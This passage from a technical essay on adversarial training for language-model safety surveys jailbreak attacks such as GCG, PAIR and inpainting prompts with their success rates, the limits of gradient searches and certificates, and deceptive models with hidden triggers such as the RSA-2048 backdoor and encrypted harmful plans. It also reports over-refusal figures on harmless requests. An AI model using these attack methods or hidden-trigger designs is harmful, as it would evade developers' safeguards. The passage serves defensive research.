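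### Adding the missing prompts

Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, argue that poor coverage is a fundamental limitation of current methods. They start from the population robust risk, $R_{\text{pop}}$, the same kind of average worst-case loss that Mądry and colleagues used for images, taken over all the real prompts that lead to harmful responses. Developers cannot average over all of these prompts, so they use a dataset, which may represent the real prompts badly. The adversary may also miss the worst edit around a given prompt. Hu and colleagues think that researchers have worked hard on the adversary's search and neglected the data.

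As evidence, they cite earlier studies in which models refused a harmful request but answered it once somebody put it in the past tense or translated it into a language rare in training data. These prompts are ordinary language that the safety training happened to leave out, and nobody had to optimise them against a particular model.

Their method, Distributional Adversarial Training (DAT), generates the missing prompts. Most language models write a response to a given prompt, but a diffusion language model can fill in any missing part of a text. Hu and colleagues gave one a harmful response and had it fill in a prompt that might have led to that response. For each harmful behaviour in their training set, they generated 1,000 prompts this way, tried them on the model they wanted to protect, and kept the 16 that drew the most harmful answers. They then ran continuous adversarial training on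 these 1,600 prompts.

They tested the trained models on 100 harmful behaviours from a separate benchmark, using five attacks:

- GCG uses gradients to find a string of characters that makes the model comply when added to the request.
- PAIR uses another language model to rewrite the request.
- Best-of-N tries 1,000 random scramblings of the text.
- Direct sampling submits the plain request 1,000 times.
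- Inpainting tries 1,024 prompts from a diffusion model.

An attack succeeds on a behaviour if an automated judge rates the answer to any attempt as harmful. The table gives the results for Meta's language model Llama 3 8B, in per cent. The last column shows how often the model answered harmless requests that sound dangerous.

| Training method | GCG | PAIR | Best-of-N | Direct | Inpainting | Any attack | Harmless requests answered |
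|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 39 | 30 | 99 | 33 | 98 | 100 | 66.0 |
| Continuous adversarial training | 4 | 13 | 0 | 0 | 88 | 88 | 46.4 |
| LAT | 9 | 15 | 0 | 1 | 94 | 94 | 44.4 |
| Circuit breakers | 3 | 9 | 56 | 13 | 92 | 94 | 67.2 |
| MixAT | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 77 | 77 | 45.6 |
| Diffusion prompts without edits | 20 | 13 | 88 | 4 | 23 | 88 | 53.6 |
| DAT | 8 | 8 | 0 | 2 | 32 | 36 | 46.4 |

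Circuit breakers redirect harmful internal states towards refusal, and their training data included the harmless requests in the last column. MixAT combines attacks on the text with edits to the embeddings.

The LAT model released by Sheshadri and colleagues resisted four of the attacks well but failed on 94 of the 100 behaviours under inpainting. A behaviour counted as a failure if at least one of 1,024 inpainting prompts worked, so the success rate per prompt could be lower than 94%. Even one success, however, is enough to refute a worst-case claim.

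A successful prompt could lie outside every region that LAT searched, or inside one where the search missed it. The other rows help separate these explanations. Continuous adversarial training and DAT search for edits similarly, but DAT starts from different prompts, and the success rate of the combined attacks drops from 88% to 36%. Training on the diffusion prompts without any edits also leaves the rate at 88%, this time because random scrambling still works. Both errors therefore matter, since correcting only one was not enough.

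The number and quality of the prompts mattered too. As Hu and colleagues increased the number of prompts per behaviour from 1 to 16, the success rate of inpainting fell from 54% to 22%. Training on the 16 most effective of the 1,000 generated prompts protected the model on 78% of behaviours, compared with 39% for the 16 least effective.

The improvement is probably smaller against other kinds of unfamiliar prompt. The inpainting attack generates its prompts the same way DAT generates its training data, so DAT had an advantage on the hardest test. The table also includes no test on past-tense or translated requests, even though failures on these motivated the work. And a diffusion model can only propose text resembling its training data, so it could supply a past-tense request but not the factors of RSA-2048.

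DAT also comes with a theorem. Let $R_{\text{diff}}$ be the average worst-case loss when the prompts come from the diffusion model instead of real text. Then:

$$|R_{\text{pop}} - R_{\text{diff}}| \le 2M\varepsilon_{\text{fit}}$$

$M$ is the largest absolute value the worst-case loss can take. The term $\varepsilon_{\text{fit}}$, written $\varepsilon$ in the original, measures how well the diffusion model imitates real text and is unrelated to the size of an edit. For a given harmful response, there are two probability distributions over the prompts that might have led to it, one for real text and one for the diffusion model. The total variation distance between them is the largest difference between their probabilities for the same set of prompts. The theorem assumes that this distance, averaged over harmful responses, is at most $\varepsilon_{\text{fit}}$. The proof uses the standard fact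 that if a quantity always lies between $-M$ and $M$, its averages under two distributions differ by at most $2M$ times the total variation distance between them.

Hu and colleagues do not measure $\varepsilon_{\text{fit}}$. The theorem also applies to the diffusion model's full output, but they trained on the small selection that worked best as attacks.

Even with a small $\varepsilon_{\text{fit}}$, the theorem would bound only the expected loss. Suppose that a failure has loss $M$, safe behaviour has loss zero, and a trained model never fails on prompts from the diffusion model. The probability of failure on real prompts is then at most $2\varepsilon_{\text{fit}}$. To bring this bound below one in a billion, $\varepsilon_{\text{fit}}$ would have to be below one in two billion, and a prompt rarer than that could still cause a catastrophe. Better data can therefore support a bound on the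 probability of failure, but not a claim about the worst input.

### Why the regions cannot simply grow

Another way to improve coverage is to allow larger edits. Hu and colleagues set the limit on the edits' norm at ten million for both DAT and their continuous adversarial training baseline, which in effect allowed edits of any size. In principle, each region then contains the embeddings of every prompt of the same length. In practice, the adversary took only 20 gradient steps on Llama 3, and the baseline still failed on 88 behaviours. A larger region does little to improve coverage if the search stays near its starting point.

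A thorough search of such a large set would run into the problem Jermyn raised, that an unrestricted adversary always wins. Suppose a fraudster asks for a message that would trick a neighbour into revealing a bank password, and a security trainer asks for a similar message to show to staff. The model should refuse the fraudster and help the trainer. Suppose also that the two prompts are equally long and that an allowed edit turns the model's internal state for the fraudster's prompt into its state for the trainer's. The rest of the network then receives the same numbers in both cases, so it must respond the same way. If developers train the model to refuse the fraudster under that edit, it will also refuse the trainer.

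So coverage and attainability pull $\varepsilon$ in opposite directions. For coverage, $\varepsilon$ must be at least $d_{\text{cover}}$, the greatest distance from any deployment state to the nearest training state. To keep the model useful, it must be smaller than $d_{\text{conflict}}$, the shortest distance from a training prompt that the model should refuse to any prompt that it should answer. A guarantee needs both:

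$$d_{\text{cover}} \le \varepsilon < d_{\text{conflict}}$$

If $d_{\text{cover}}$ is larger than $d_{\text{conflict}}$, no choice of $\varepsilon$ works, but developers can try to change the distances. Adding varied prompts, as DAT does, reduces $d_{\text{cover}}$ without larger edits. Training can also change $f$ so that harmful and harmless requests produce states that are further apart, which increases $d_{\text{conflict}}$. The conflict disappears for content that no prompt should elicit, because a model could lose the ability to produce it. But many dangerous actions, such as deleting files or moving money, are wrong only in some contexts.

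In the blind-spot study, Zhang and colleagues argue that when inputs vary in many independent ways, no practical amount of data can cover all the blind spots, because the number of examples needed grows too quickly. Language varies in many ways, so their argument gives a reason to doubt that more data will be enough.

Experiments already show a loss of usefulness, though its size differs greatly between models. Fu and Wang had an automated judge compare models' answers with those of an older reference model. After continuous adversarial training, Mistral 7B's win rate fell from 91% to 16%, while Qwen2.5 7B's fell only from 91% to 77%. One version of WARDEN reduced the average success rate of attacks on Llama 3 8B to 0%, but the model then answered only 65% of simple, harmless queries. A less aggressive version kept the model about as useful as the baseline, and attacks succeeded 4.5% of the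 time.

How much helpfulness a model loses to LAT depends on which harmless requests the test includes. Sheshadri and colleagues found that their LAT-trained Llama 3 still answered 99.8% of harmless requests, and its score on a broad knowledge test fell only from 63.8% to 61.3%. On the harmless but dangerous-sounding requests that Hu and colleagues used, the share answered fell from 66% to 44%. These requests probably produce states close to those of harmful ones, so the conflict should appear on them first.

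Some of this burden may add no protection, because many states in the searched regions may not correspond to any prompt. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves that, under certain assumptions about the network, adding a fixed list of numbers to a model's activations at every token, known as steering, almost surely produces a state that no prompt can produce. The proof does not apply directly to LAT, which chooses a separate edit for each token, but the underlying reason does. A model accepts only finitely many prompts, and their states are isolated points in a continuous space.

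Mishra and colleagues also tested a LAT-trained Llama 3 8B. It gave no harmful answers to plain harmful requests, even when they forced its response to begin with "Here", but steering succeeded on 91% of the requests. A model can therefore fail under steering and still resist simple attacks through text. However, a prompt might only need to bring the model close to a steered state to cause the same behaviour, and Mishra and colleagues leave open how close real prompts can come.

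The University of Oxford master's project proposal *Enhancing safety alignment in LLMs via realistic latent adversarial training* would restrict the adversary to states that some valid prompt can produce. The adversary could then search more widely without wasting the model's capacity on impossible attacks. But if those states are isolated points, a gradient search cannot move smoothly between them.

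## Why a gradient search that finds nothing does not prove safety

Suppose developers solved the coverage problem, so that every state a deployed model could reach lay inside the searched regions. A guarantee would still need the search premise that the adversary finds a failure if the regions contain one. Projected gradient descent does not guarantee this. Any failure it finds is real, and anyone can confirm it by running the model. If it finds nothing, developers cannot tell from that result whether the regions contain no failure or the search missed one.

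### Lower and upper bounds

Let $h(\delta)$ be the harm a model does under an edit $\delta$, and let $h^*$ be the greatest harm that any allowed edit can cause. An attack stops at one particular edit, and the harm there cannot exceed $h^*$, so its result is a lower bound on the worst case. A certificate is an upper bound, a level that the harm provably never exceeds:

$$h_{\text{attack}} \le h^* \le h_{\text{certificate}}$$

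Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, describe measuring robustness in these terms. A worst-case claim says that $h^*$ is acceptably low, so it needs an upper bound. No attack can establish the claim, although a stronger attack may refute it. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) point out in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that an attacker needs only one way past a defence, while a defender has to show that no attack can succeed.

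LAT adds a further problem because it adjusts the weights to reduce $h_{\text{attack}}$, which is only a lower bound on $h^*$, the quantity developers care about. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato et al., 2018) calls the gap between the true risk and the measured risk a model's "obscurity" to the adversary. Training can reduce $h_{\text{attack}}$ by removing failures, which makes the model safer, or by making them harder to find, which only increases the model's obscurity.

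### A search that misses the harm

Take a model with a single activation $z$ that the adversary can set anywhere from −1 to 1, and suppose the harm is:

$$h(z) = 10\cdot\max(0,\; z-0.9)$$

The harm is zero until $z$ reaches 0.9, then climbs to 1 at $z=1$. PGD starts from the unedited state, $z=0$, where the slope is exactly zero. The search therefore has no direction to move in, and it returns a maximum harm of 0 although the true maximum is 1.

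Random restarts solve this version of the problem. A start chosen uniformly from the range has a 5% chance of landing above 0.9, where the slope leads to the maximum. The chance that 100 starts all miss is $0.95^{100}$, or about 0.6%.

Now suppose there are ten such activations and the harm appears only when all of them exceed 0.9:

$$h(z_1,\dots,z_{10}) = 10\cdot\max\big(0,\; \min(z_1,\dots,z_{10})-0.9\big)$$

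A random start has a slope to follow only if all ten values are above 0.9, which has a probability of $0.05^{10}$, or about $10^{-13}$. Even with 100,000 restarts, as many as Mądry and colleagues used, the search would have only about one chance in a hundred million of finding the harm.

The search is difficult because harm requires all ten conditions at once, not because of the number of activations. If each activation could cause harm on its own, the search would find a slope in at least one of them from about 40% of random starts.

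### A bound that reports harm where there is none

The simplest certificates use interval arithmetic, which passes a range of values through each step of a calculation instead of a single number. In the one-activation example, $z$ lies between −1 and 1, so $z-0.9$ lies between −1.9 and 0.1. Replacing negative values with zero gives a range from 0 to 0.1. Multiplying by ten gives a range from 0 to 1, and its upper bound is the true maximum.

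A model that computes $h(z)$ twice and subtracts one copy from the other always outputs 0, whatever $z$ is. But interval arithmetic records only that each copy lies between 0 and 1, not that the two are always equal. It therefore allows the first to be 1 while the second is 0, and reports a possible harm of 1.

For both models, PGD from $z=0$ returns 0 and interval arithmetic returns 1. Only one of the models can do harm, but a developer with just these two results could not tell which. A loose certificate may lead developers to reject a safe model, but a weak attack may lead them to approve a dangerous one.

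Both errors occur in real networks. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) translated image classifiers into a form that an exact solver could handle. For each image, given enough time, the solver either finds an allowed change that fools the network or proves that none exists. The table covers four networks with the same design, each trained for a different limit on the changes. It shows the percentage of handwritten digits that each method counts as vulnerable, including those the network already gets wrong. Pixel values run from 0 to 1.

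| Largest change to a pixel | Failures found by PGD | True figure | Earlier certified upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.11 | 4.38 | 5.82 |
| 0.2 | 9.54 | 10.68 | 17.50 |
| 0.3 | 22.70 | 25.79 | 35.03 |
| 0.4 | 39.22 | 48.98 | 62.49 |

PGD missed about 6% of the failures at the smallest limit and 20% at the largest. The increase matters for LAT because developers would need large regions to cover deployment. However, these networks were trained using a certificate rather than PGD. On another network, trained against PGD with a limit of 0.1, PGD found a failure rate of 9.03%, while the true rate was 9.74%.

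### Defences that only hid the gradient

Researchers have often built something similar to the flat stretch in the worked example into their defences. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from a major 2018 conference that were all said to resist attackers with full access to the network. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, which are missing, random or too extreme to guide a search. New attacks broke six of the seven completely and the other partially.

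One of the broken defences, thermometer encoding, replaced each pixel's brightness with a row of ones and zeros. This conversion happens in jumps, so it has no useful gradient. With adversarial training, the defence seemed to keep 80% accuracy under attack. Athalye and colleagues ran the real encoding forwards but substituted a smooth approximation when they computed the gradient. Accuracy fell to 30%, well below the roughly 50% that adversarial training achieved without the encoding. Training had taught the network to resist the weaker attack but not the stronger one.

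In principle, training could hide a gradient even if no designer intends it and the model is not deceptive. Suppose that harm initially rises steadily from 0 at $z=-1$ to 1 at $z=1$, so that PGD easily finds the maximum. Training might reduce the harm to zero everywhere or reshape it into the function $h(z)$ above. PGD from $z=0$ would find zero harm in both cases, so the training loss would not favor the safe result.

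The evidence suggests that training against PGD usually does better than this, at least for images. Athalye and colleagues could not overturn the results that Mądry and colleagues reported. Uesato and colleagues tried an attack that estimates the slope by comparing the loss at pairs of points some distance apart, instead of using the network's gradient, so it can detect a rise that the exact gradient misses. This attack cut the accuracy of a defence called PixelDefend from 75% to below 10%, but it did not push the accuracy of the network trained against PGD noticeably below the 47% already measured.

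In *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017) used an exact solver to find the provably smallest change that would fool a network with fewer than 100 hidden neurons. Training against PGD made that change 4.2 times larger on the examples they compared. No future attack can succeed with a smaller change than the solver found, so the training had removed nearby failures on those examples.

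Developers can check for five signs, listed by Athalye and colleagues, that hidden gradients are undermining the search. These include attacks that do better without gradients than with them, and attacks that still fail when the allowed change is unlimited. But Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) warn in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that some defences hide their gradients without showing these signs, so passing the checks does not prove that the search is complete.

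### What many similar maxima can show

Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD many times and found maxima that were far apart but had similar losses, which is better evidence than a single failed search. They conjectured that other gradient-based attacks would not find maxima with much higher loss, and that a network that resists PGD would therefore resist all such attacks.

The restarts do limit how many starting points could lead to a much higher maximum. If a fraction $q$ of them did, the chance that 100,000 independent starts would all miss it is $(1-q)^{100{,}000}$, which drops below 5% once $q$ exceeds about 0.003%. So for each image tested, it is reasonable to conclude that fewer than about three starts in 100,000 lead to a much higher loss. In the ten-activation example, the fraction is about one in ten trillion, so this test could easily miss the harm.

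Carlini and Katz's team found cases where restarting a gradient attack did not help. On average, the attack's changes to an image were about 12% larger than the smallest that would work, but in many cases the smallest change was 30% or 40% smaller than the one the attack found. Gradient descent reached the smallest change if the team first moved the image slightly towards it, but moving the image in random directions made little difference.

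Mądry and colleagues compare limiting the attacker to gradient-based methods with a limit used in cryptography, where a system counts as secure if no attacker with realistic computing power can break it. Such a limit makes sense when failures come only from attackers who have to search for them, but a deployed AI system also receives inputs that nobody chose as an attack. For example, if a newspaper printed the factors of RSA-2048, a model could read them without anyone having run a gradient search.

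### Gradient searches on language models

Search is harder in text than in images because an attacker has to choose whole tokens and cannot move smoothly from one to the next. *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (2023) measured this difficulty by running two automated attacks on problems with known solutions. The solutions, found by brute force, were short token sequences that made GPT-2, an early language model, produce an unlikely word. One attack solved 11% of the problems and the other 3%. With ten times as many tokens, the attacks solved 31% and 10%.

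Newer attacks have not solved this problem. Schwinn and colleagues argue that evaluations using automated attacks still overestimate robustness, because the attacks often fail even against undefended models and do worse than skilled people. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) re-examined 12 defences for language models, most of which had originally been reported to have attack success rates near zero. Stronger searches adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Nasr and colleagues still consider gradient attacks on language models unreliable and generally recommend searching directly in text.

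*MixAT* (2025) reports tests of a released Llama 3 8B model that had undergone LAT. GCG, a gradient attack, succeeded on 47.5% of harmful requests against the original model and on none against the LAT model. But when a request counted as a failure if any of the paper's attacks worked, the LAT model's failure rate was 40%. GCG's result was therefore far below the worst case. This gap does not prove that GCG's gradients were hidden, because the attacks explored different kinds of prompt.

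LAT's adversary has an advantage over these text attacks because activations, like pixels, can change smoothly. The 2023 study also attacked models that accept images, and its gradient search succeeded every time on those models. In *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026), researchers used 500 gradient steps to edit the embeddings of harmful requests. Without restrictions, the attack almost always succeeded against every defence they compared, so they had to limit it. The successful unrestricted edits barely changed the length or direction of the embeddings.

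This supports the search premise, since a gradient adversary clearly can find failures inside language models. It is less encouraging about the safety of the trained models. The LAT run described earlier used only 16 gradient steps, and a longer search may find failures that a short one misses. Some of those failures may also lie outside the region that LAT searched.

Language models also have a milder version of the flat stretch in the worked example. In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) gradually turned the activations of six models towards chosen directions and measured the effect on a later layer. Small turns had little effect, but beyond a certain angle the effect grew quickly. Researchers call the flat part an activation plateau.

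The plateaus were narrower for turns towards a single concept, such as wealth or gender, than for turns towards a mixture of two. This resembles the example in which several activations have to change together, but the effect was much weaker. For two equally sensitive concepts, the fitted formula implies that a turn towards an even mixture has to go only about 5% further than a turn towards either one before the model reacts.

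Plateaus like these should not stop PGD, which can follow even a faint slope because it takes steps of a fixed size. But they may become more of a problem in larger models. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) found that the boundaries between flat regions become sharper as training continues and models grow. Sharper boundaries make it harder for a search to detect that behaviour is about to change. None of this work measured models after LAT, so it doesn't show whether LAT widens the flat regions.

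### Flipping the internal switch

Any practical gradient search over inputs fails on the RSA-2048 model in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*. The model checks for an exact product, so two numbers that are almost the right factors give the search no more guidance than two random ones.

Jermyn replied that a latent adversary can bypass the check by editing the signal that records its result, as if flipping a switch. Jermyn weakly suspected that deception would take this form early in training, where one part of the network detects whether it is in training and a switch acts on the answer.

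Christiano gave a reason to expect such a switch. Gradient descent makes part of a network capable only if that part is useful during training. A model that competently pursues a harmful aim would therefore have to rely on abilities it already uses for ordinary tasks, and something would have to redirect them toward that aim.

Refusals do have something like a switch. In *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) found two regions in the activations of Llama 3 8B Instruct, one associated with refusing a request and the other with complying. Later layers tend to pull nearby activations further into each region. Moving the activations for a single token into the refusal region was enough to make the model refuse a harmless request.

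This switch was relatively easy to find because the researchers had examples of both behaviours. The difference between the model's activations on harmful and harmless requests gave them the direction to push. Nobody has examples of the RSA-2048 model misbehaving, so a search would have to find the direction by following the loss. If harm depends on one signal with a threshold, as in the first worked example, the search could start where the loss is flat, but a few restarts would probably find the switch. Restarts are almost useless if the same information is spread over ten activations that all have to change together.

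A model could also do without a switch. Jermyn acknowledged that the model's calculations might be encrypted, so that changing activations in one place would not reliably control the output. For example, anyone can encrypt a message using RSA-2048, but only someone with the factors can decrypt it. A model could carry encrypted instructions for a harmful plan and decrypt them once its input contained the factors. Forcing the model to act as if the check had succeeded would not trigger the plan, because the model still could not decrypt the instructions.

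Jermyn thought encryption was unlikely in models that were not actively trying to deceive people. There is also no obvious reason for ordinary training to produce anything so elaborate, though a saboteur might have reason to build it. Quanta Magazine's *In Neural Networks, Unbreakable Locks Can Hide Invisible Doors* describes a proof by Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, any classifier can contain a backdoor that no practical test of its inputs and outputs can detect. They also proved that in some simple networks, even full inspection of the weights will not reveal a backdoor.

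The theorem concerns detection, so it does not rule out removing a backdoor without finding it. LAT has weakened some planted backdoors without finding them first. But developers who cannot detect a backdoor cannot confirm that training removed it.

### Why exact verification is hard in principle

If a search cannot prove that a region is safe, the alternative is to verify the whole region. For many networks, this is a precise mathematical problem. A ReLU neuron is on when its input is positive, and it passes that input on unchanged. Otherwise it is off and outputs zero. Once we know which neurons are on, the network is linear, and a computer can find its maximum efficiently. But if $n$ neurons could be on or off within the region, there are up to $2^n$ combinations to check.

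Carlini and Katz's team note, citing earlier work by Katz and others, that deciding whether such a region contains a failure is NP-complete. A fast method for every case would therefore give a fast method for every problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. One of these is 3-SAT, which asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of simple logical conditions. A ReLU network can represent such a list so that its output crosses a threshold exactly when a solution exists, so a fast verifier for all ReLU networks would also solve 3-SAT quickly.

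In October 2026, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that 3-SAT takes exponential time in the worst case. The refutation came with a machine-checked proof, and researchers posted simpler proofs within days, as Lance Fortnow reports in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Any lower limit on verification time that relied on this hypothesis has lost its support. NP-hardness results still stand because they do not depend on the hypothesis. A method that runs faster than exponential time can still be impractical. For example, one that takes $2^{\sqrt{n}}$ steps would need about $10^{30}$ of them when $n$ is 10,000.

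However, NP-hardness implies only that no method is fast on every network, unless every problem in NP has a fast solution. The hardest cases may be very different from the networks that developers train. One of the networks that Tjeng and colleagues verified had 4,804 ReLU neurons, but only about 121 of them could switch between on and off across the allowed changes to a typical image. That still leaves up to $10^{36}$ combinations, but their solver could rule out almost all of them together, so it examined fewer than two branches per image on average. It resolved the whole test set in roughly ten hours, at about 3.5 seconds per image.

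Training against an attack can leave a network much harder to verify than training designed for verification. The network above was trained using a certificate. Another with the same design was trained against PGD, and about 546 of its neurons remained undecided for a typical image. Verification took almost 40 times as long, and the solver ran out of time on some images, so the true share of vulnerable images could be anywhere from 4.21% to 7.21%.

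Tjeng and colleagues also applied verification to a network with more than 100,000 ReLU neurons, leaving only 0.31% of the images unresolved. This is still far from verifying a language model. Schwinn and colleagues report that most certification methods have not scaled even to large image datasets, and that the size of language models and the complexity of text widen the gap between attacks and certificates.

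A verifier could handle Hubinger's model correctly without factoring RSA-2048. If it could not rule out the check succeeding, it would not certify the model, which is the right answer. But a loose verifier would also fail to certify many harmless models, just as Hubinger's overseer would reject any model it could not understand. To get a useful certificate, developers would need either a model trained to be easy to verify or one of the special settings in which a gradient search provably finds the maximum.

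## Special cases in which a gradient adversary does support a proof

A gradient search provably finds the maximum of a function with only one peak, because uphill steps of a suitable size lead there from any starting point. The harm a network does, as a function of its activations, rarely has only one peak, but developers can sometimes ensure that it does by restricting the adversary differently.

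### Charging the adversary for each change

In LAT, the adversary can make any edit up to size ε for free, and no edit beyond it. Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, replace this hard limit with a price. Take a training example $z_0$, an altered version $z$, and a network with weights $\theta$ whose loss on $z$ is $\ell(\theta;z)$. The cost $c(z,z_0)$ measures the size of the change, for instance as half the squared distance, and $\gamma$ is the price per unit of cost. The adversary looks for the change that leaves the highest loss after paying:

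$$\phi_\gamma(\theta;z_0)=\max_z\;\{\ell(\theta;z)-\gamma\,c(z,z_0)\}$$

The example could be an image or, in principle, the list of activations that LAT edits.

The loss has to be smooth, which means that over any distance $d$ its gradient changes by at most $Ld$, for some constant $L$. This limits how sharply the loss can curve upwards. Half the squared distance curves upwards at a constant rate of 1, so subtracting $\gamma$ times the cost bends the adversary's objective downwards by $\gamma$. In one dimension:

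$$\frac{d^2}{dz^2}\big(\ell(\theta;z)-\gamma\,c(z,z_0)\big)\le L-\gamma$$

If $\gamma$ is greater than $L$, the objective is strongly concave, meaning that it curves downwards everywhere at a rate of at least $\gamma-L$. It has a single peak, and each step of a gradient search removes at least a fixed fraction of the remaining distance to it.

On a strongly concave function, developers can also tell how close the search has come to the maximum. If the gradient has length $g$ where the search stops, the true maximum is at most $g^2/(2(\gamma-L))$ above the value found. Adding this amount to that value gives an upper bound on the worst case, which an ordinary attack cannot provide.

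### A worked example

Suppose the loss is $1-\cos z$, the original example is $z_0=1$, and the cost is $\tfrac12(z-1)^2$. The second derivative of the loss is $\cos z$, which never exceeds 1, so $L=1$.

With a penalty parameter of $\gamma=2$, the adversary maximises $1-\cos z-(z-1)^2$. This function has one maximum, 0.679, at about $z=1.499$. If a search stops at $z=1.5$, the slope there is about −0.0025, so the true maximum is at most 0.000003 higher than the value found.

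With a penalty of $\gamma=0.1$, the curvature is $\cos z-0.1$, which is positive in some places and negative in others. The objective now has four local maxima. The highest is at $z=2.95$, with a value of 1.79, and the next is at $z=-2.76$, with a value of 1.22. A search from the original example happens to reach the highest one, but a search from $z=-1$ stops at $z=-2.76$. The slope is zero at all four maxima, so a zero slope doesn't identify the highest one.

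The high penalty $\gamma$ that produces a single peak also keeps the adversary close to $z_0$. At $\gamma=2$ the best change moves $z$ by about 0.5, and at $\gamma=0.1$ by almost 2. In general, the length of the best change is at most the length of the loss's gradient at $z_0$ divided by $\gamma-L$. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that when the penalty is low, their method "becomes a heuristic like other methods". Their method also did worse than other heuristics against large attacks.

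### What the certificate covers

By the definition of $\phi_\gamma$, the loss at every possible $z$ satisfies:

$$\ell(\theta;z)\le\phi_\gamma(\theta;z_0)+\gamma\,c(z,z_0)$$

Once the search has found $\phi_\gamma$, this inequality limits the loss everywhere, including at points that the search never evaluated. In the example with $\gamma=2$, no $z$ within 0.499 of the original can have a loss above 0.928. The limit is exact, because the loss at $z=1.499$ is 0.928. Within a distance of 2, the limit is 4.68, which is useless because this loss never exceeds 2.

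A gradient adversary can therefore support a worst-case claim about a region around one example, if the smoothness constant is known and the region is small enough. The main theorem of Sinha and colleagues concerns averages. It compares the source of the training examples, $P_0$, with other sources $P$ by their Wasserstein distance $W_c$, the lowest average cost of turning one into the other by moving examples. For $n$ training examples $z_i$, the theorem gives, with high probability:

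$$\max_{P:\,W_c(P,P_0)\le\rho}\mathbb{E}_P[\ell(\theta;Z)]\;\le\;\gamma\rho+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\phi_\gamma(\theta;z_i)+\Delta_n$$

The term $\gamma\rho$ accounts for the average movement $\rho$ that the theorem allows. The sum averages the adversary's results over the training examples, and $\Delta_n$ accounts for sampling error.

Since $\rho$ limits only the average movement, $P$ may move one example in a million a very long way. The theorem therefore covers some rare and distant inputs that a hard limit on each edit would exclude. But it bounds only the expected loss, to which a rare failure adds very little. This bound would limit the probability of unacceptable behaviour only if all such behaviour had a high loss.

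WARDEN, the training method of Zhang and colleagues, also considers the worst of many nearby distributions, but it provides no such certificate. Finding the worst weighting of the training prompts is a convex problem in a single variable, and one version of WARDEN solves it at every training step. However, the losses being weighted come from an ordinary gradient attack on the embeddings. The attack may underestimate those losses, so WARDEN can still underestimate the worst case even when it solves the weighting problem exactly. Zhang and colleagues report attack success rates rather than a bound.

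### What a large language model would have to satisfy

Even on handwritten digits, the conditions held only approximately. Sinha and colleagues trained a small network with smooth neurons to at least 99% accuracy, and it resisted small attacks better than a network trained against PGD. The adversary's problem was strongly concave for 98% of the training images. Their suggested check calculates the curvature at each training example, which does not prove that the curvature stays within the limit away from those examples. Sinha and colleagues also left $\Delta_n$ out of the certificates they plotted, and they warn that the full bounds may be too large for security-critical uses.

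Smoothness is much harder to guarantee for language models. Many of them use smooth neurons, so a constant $L$ may exist over a limited region, but a penalty above $L$ is useful only if $L$ is fairly small. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (2025) shows how large such constants can become for a simpler quantity, how fast a network's output can change. With this rate held below 10, a transformer (the type of network behind most language models) with 145 million parameters predicted internet text with 21% accuracy. To match the 39.4% of a normally trained model, the proven limit on the rate had to rise to $10^{264}$. The true rate may be far lower, but a penalty based on a constant that large would rule out any meaningful edit.

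The sampling term $\Delta_n$ is another problem because, in one version of the theorem, it grows with $\sqrt{d/n}$, where $d$ is the number of weights and $n$ is the number of training prompts. The bound is informative only if $\Delta_n$ is small compared with the loss, but for a model with eight billion weights and 10,000 training prompts, the square root is about 900. Developers can avoid $\Delta_n$ by applying the method to a fixed set of test prompts, but the result then holds only on average over the regions around those prompts.

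The theorem also assumes that the training examples are independent draws from $P_0$ and that the deployment distribution stays within distance $\rho$ of $P_0$. Developers choose safety prompts deliberately, and nobody has measured how far these prompts are from the deployment distribution.

### A theorem for a simplified transformer

If the network is simple enough, algebra can be used to prove a limit on what the adversary can achieve. Fu and Wang proved their limit on the error an attacker can cause in this way. Each prompt in their setup consists of $N$ solved examples followed by a question $x_q$. Each example pairs a list of numbers $x_i$ with an answer $y_i=w\cdot x_i$, where the hidden weights $w$ are different for every prompt. The network has to work out the rule from the examples and apply it to $x_q$.

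An embedding matrix turns each $x_i$ into an embedding. During training, the adversary can move the embedding of each example by up to ε. At test time, an attacker can change the last $M$ examples themselves, each by up to $r$. This imitates an attack that adds text to the end of a prompt.

Fu and Wang replace the adversary's maximum with a formula that is provably at least as large, then find the weights that minimise the formula. No gradient search for edits appears in the proof, so the result does not depend on PGD finding the worst edit. It also does not show that PGD would find it. The average squared error under the worst attack is at most:

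$$O\!\left(\frac{(1+Mr^2/N^2)\sum_i\sigma_i^4}{\sigma_{\min}^4+\varepsilon^4}\right)+O(1)$$

The singular values $\sigma_i$ measure how much the embedding matrix stretches its input in different directions, and $O$ omits constant factors. The first term shrinks as ε grows, but the second does not.

The formula for the trained model suggests why. Take inputs that are single numbers with a variance of 1, an embedding matrix fixed at 1, and a very large number of examples. The trained model's answer is then:

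$$\hat y=\frac{w\,x_q}{1+\varepsilon^2}$$

At $\varepsilon=3$ the model outputs one tenth of the correct value, and an attacker's influence on the output also falls to a tenth. As $\varepsilon$ grows further, the output approaches zero for every input. An attacker can't change a constant zero output, but it is useless. Its error does not depend on $\varepsilon$, so it belongs in the second term. In the full model, training also adjusts the embedding matrix, which could offset some of this shrinkage.

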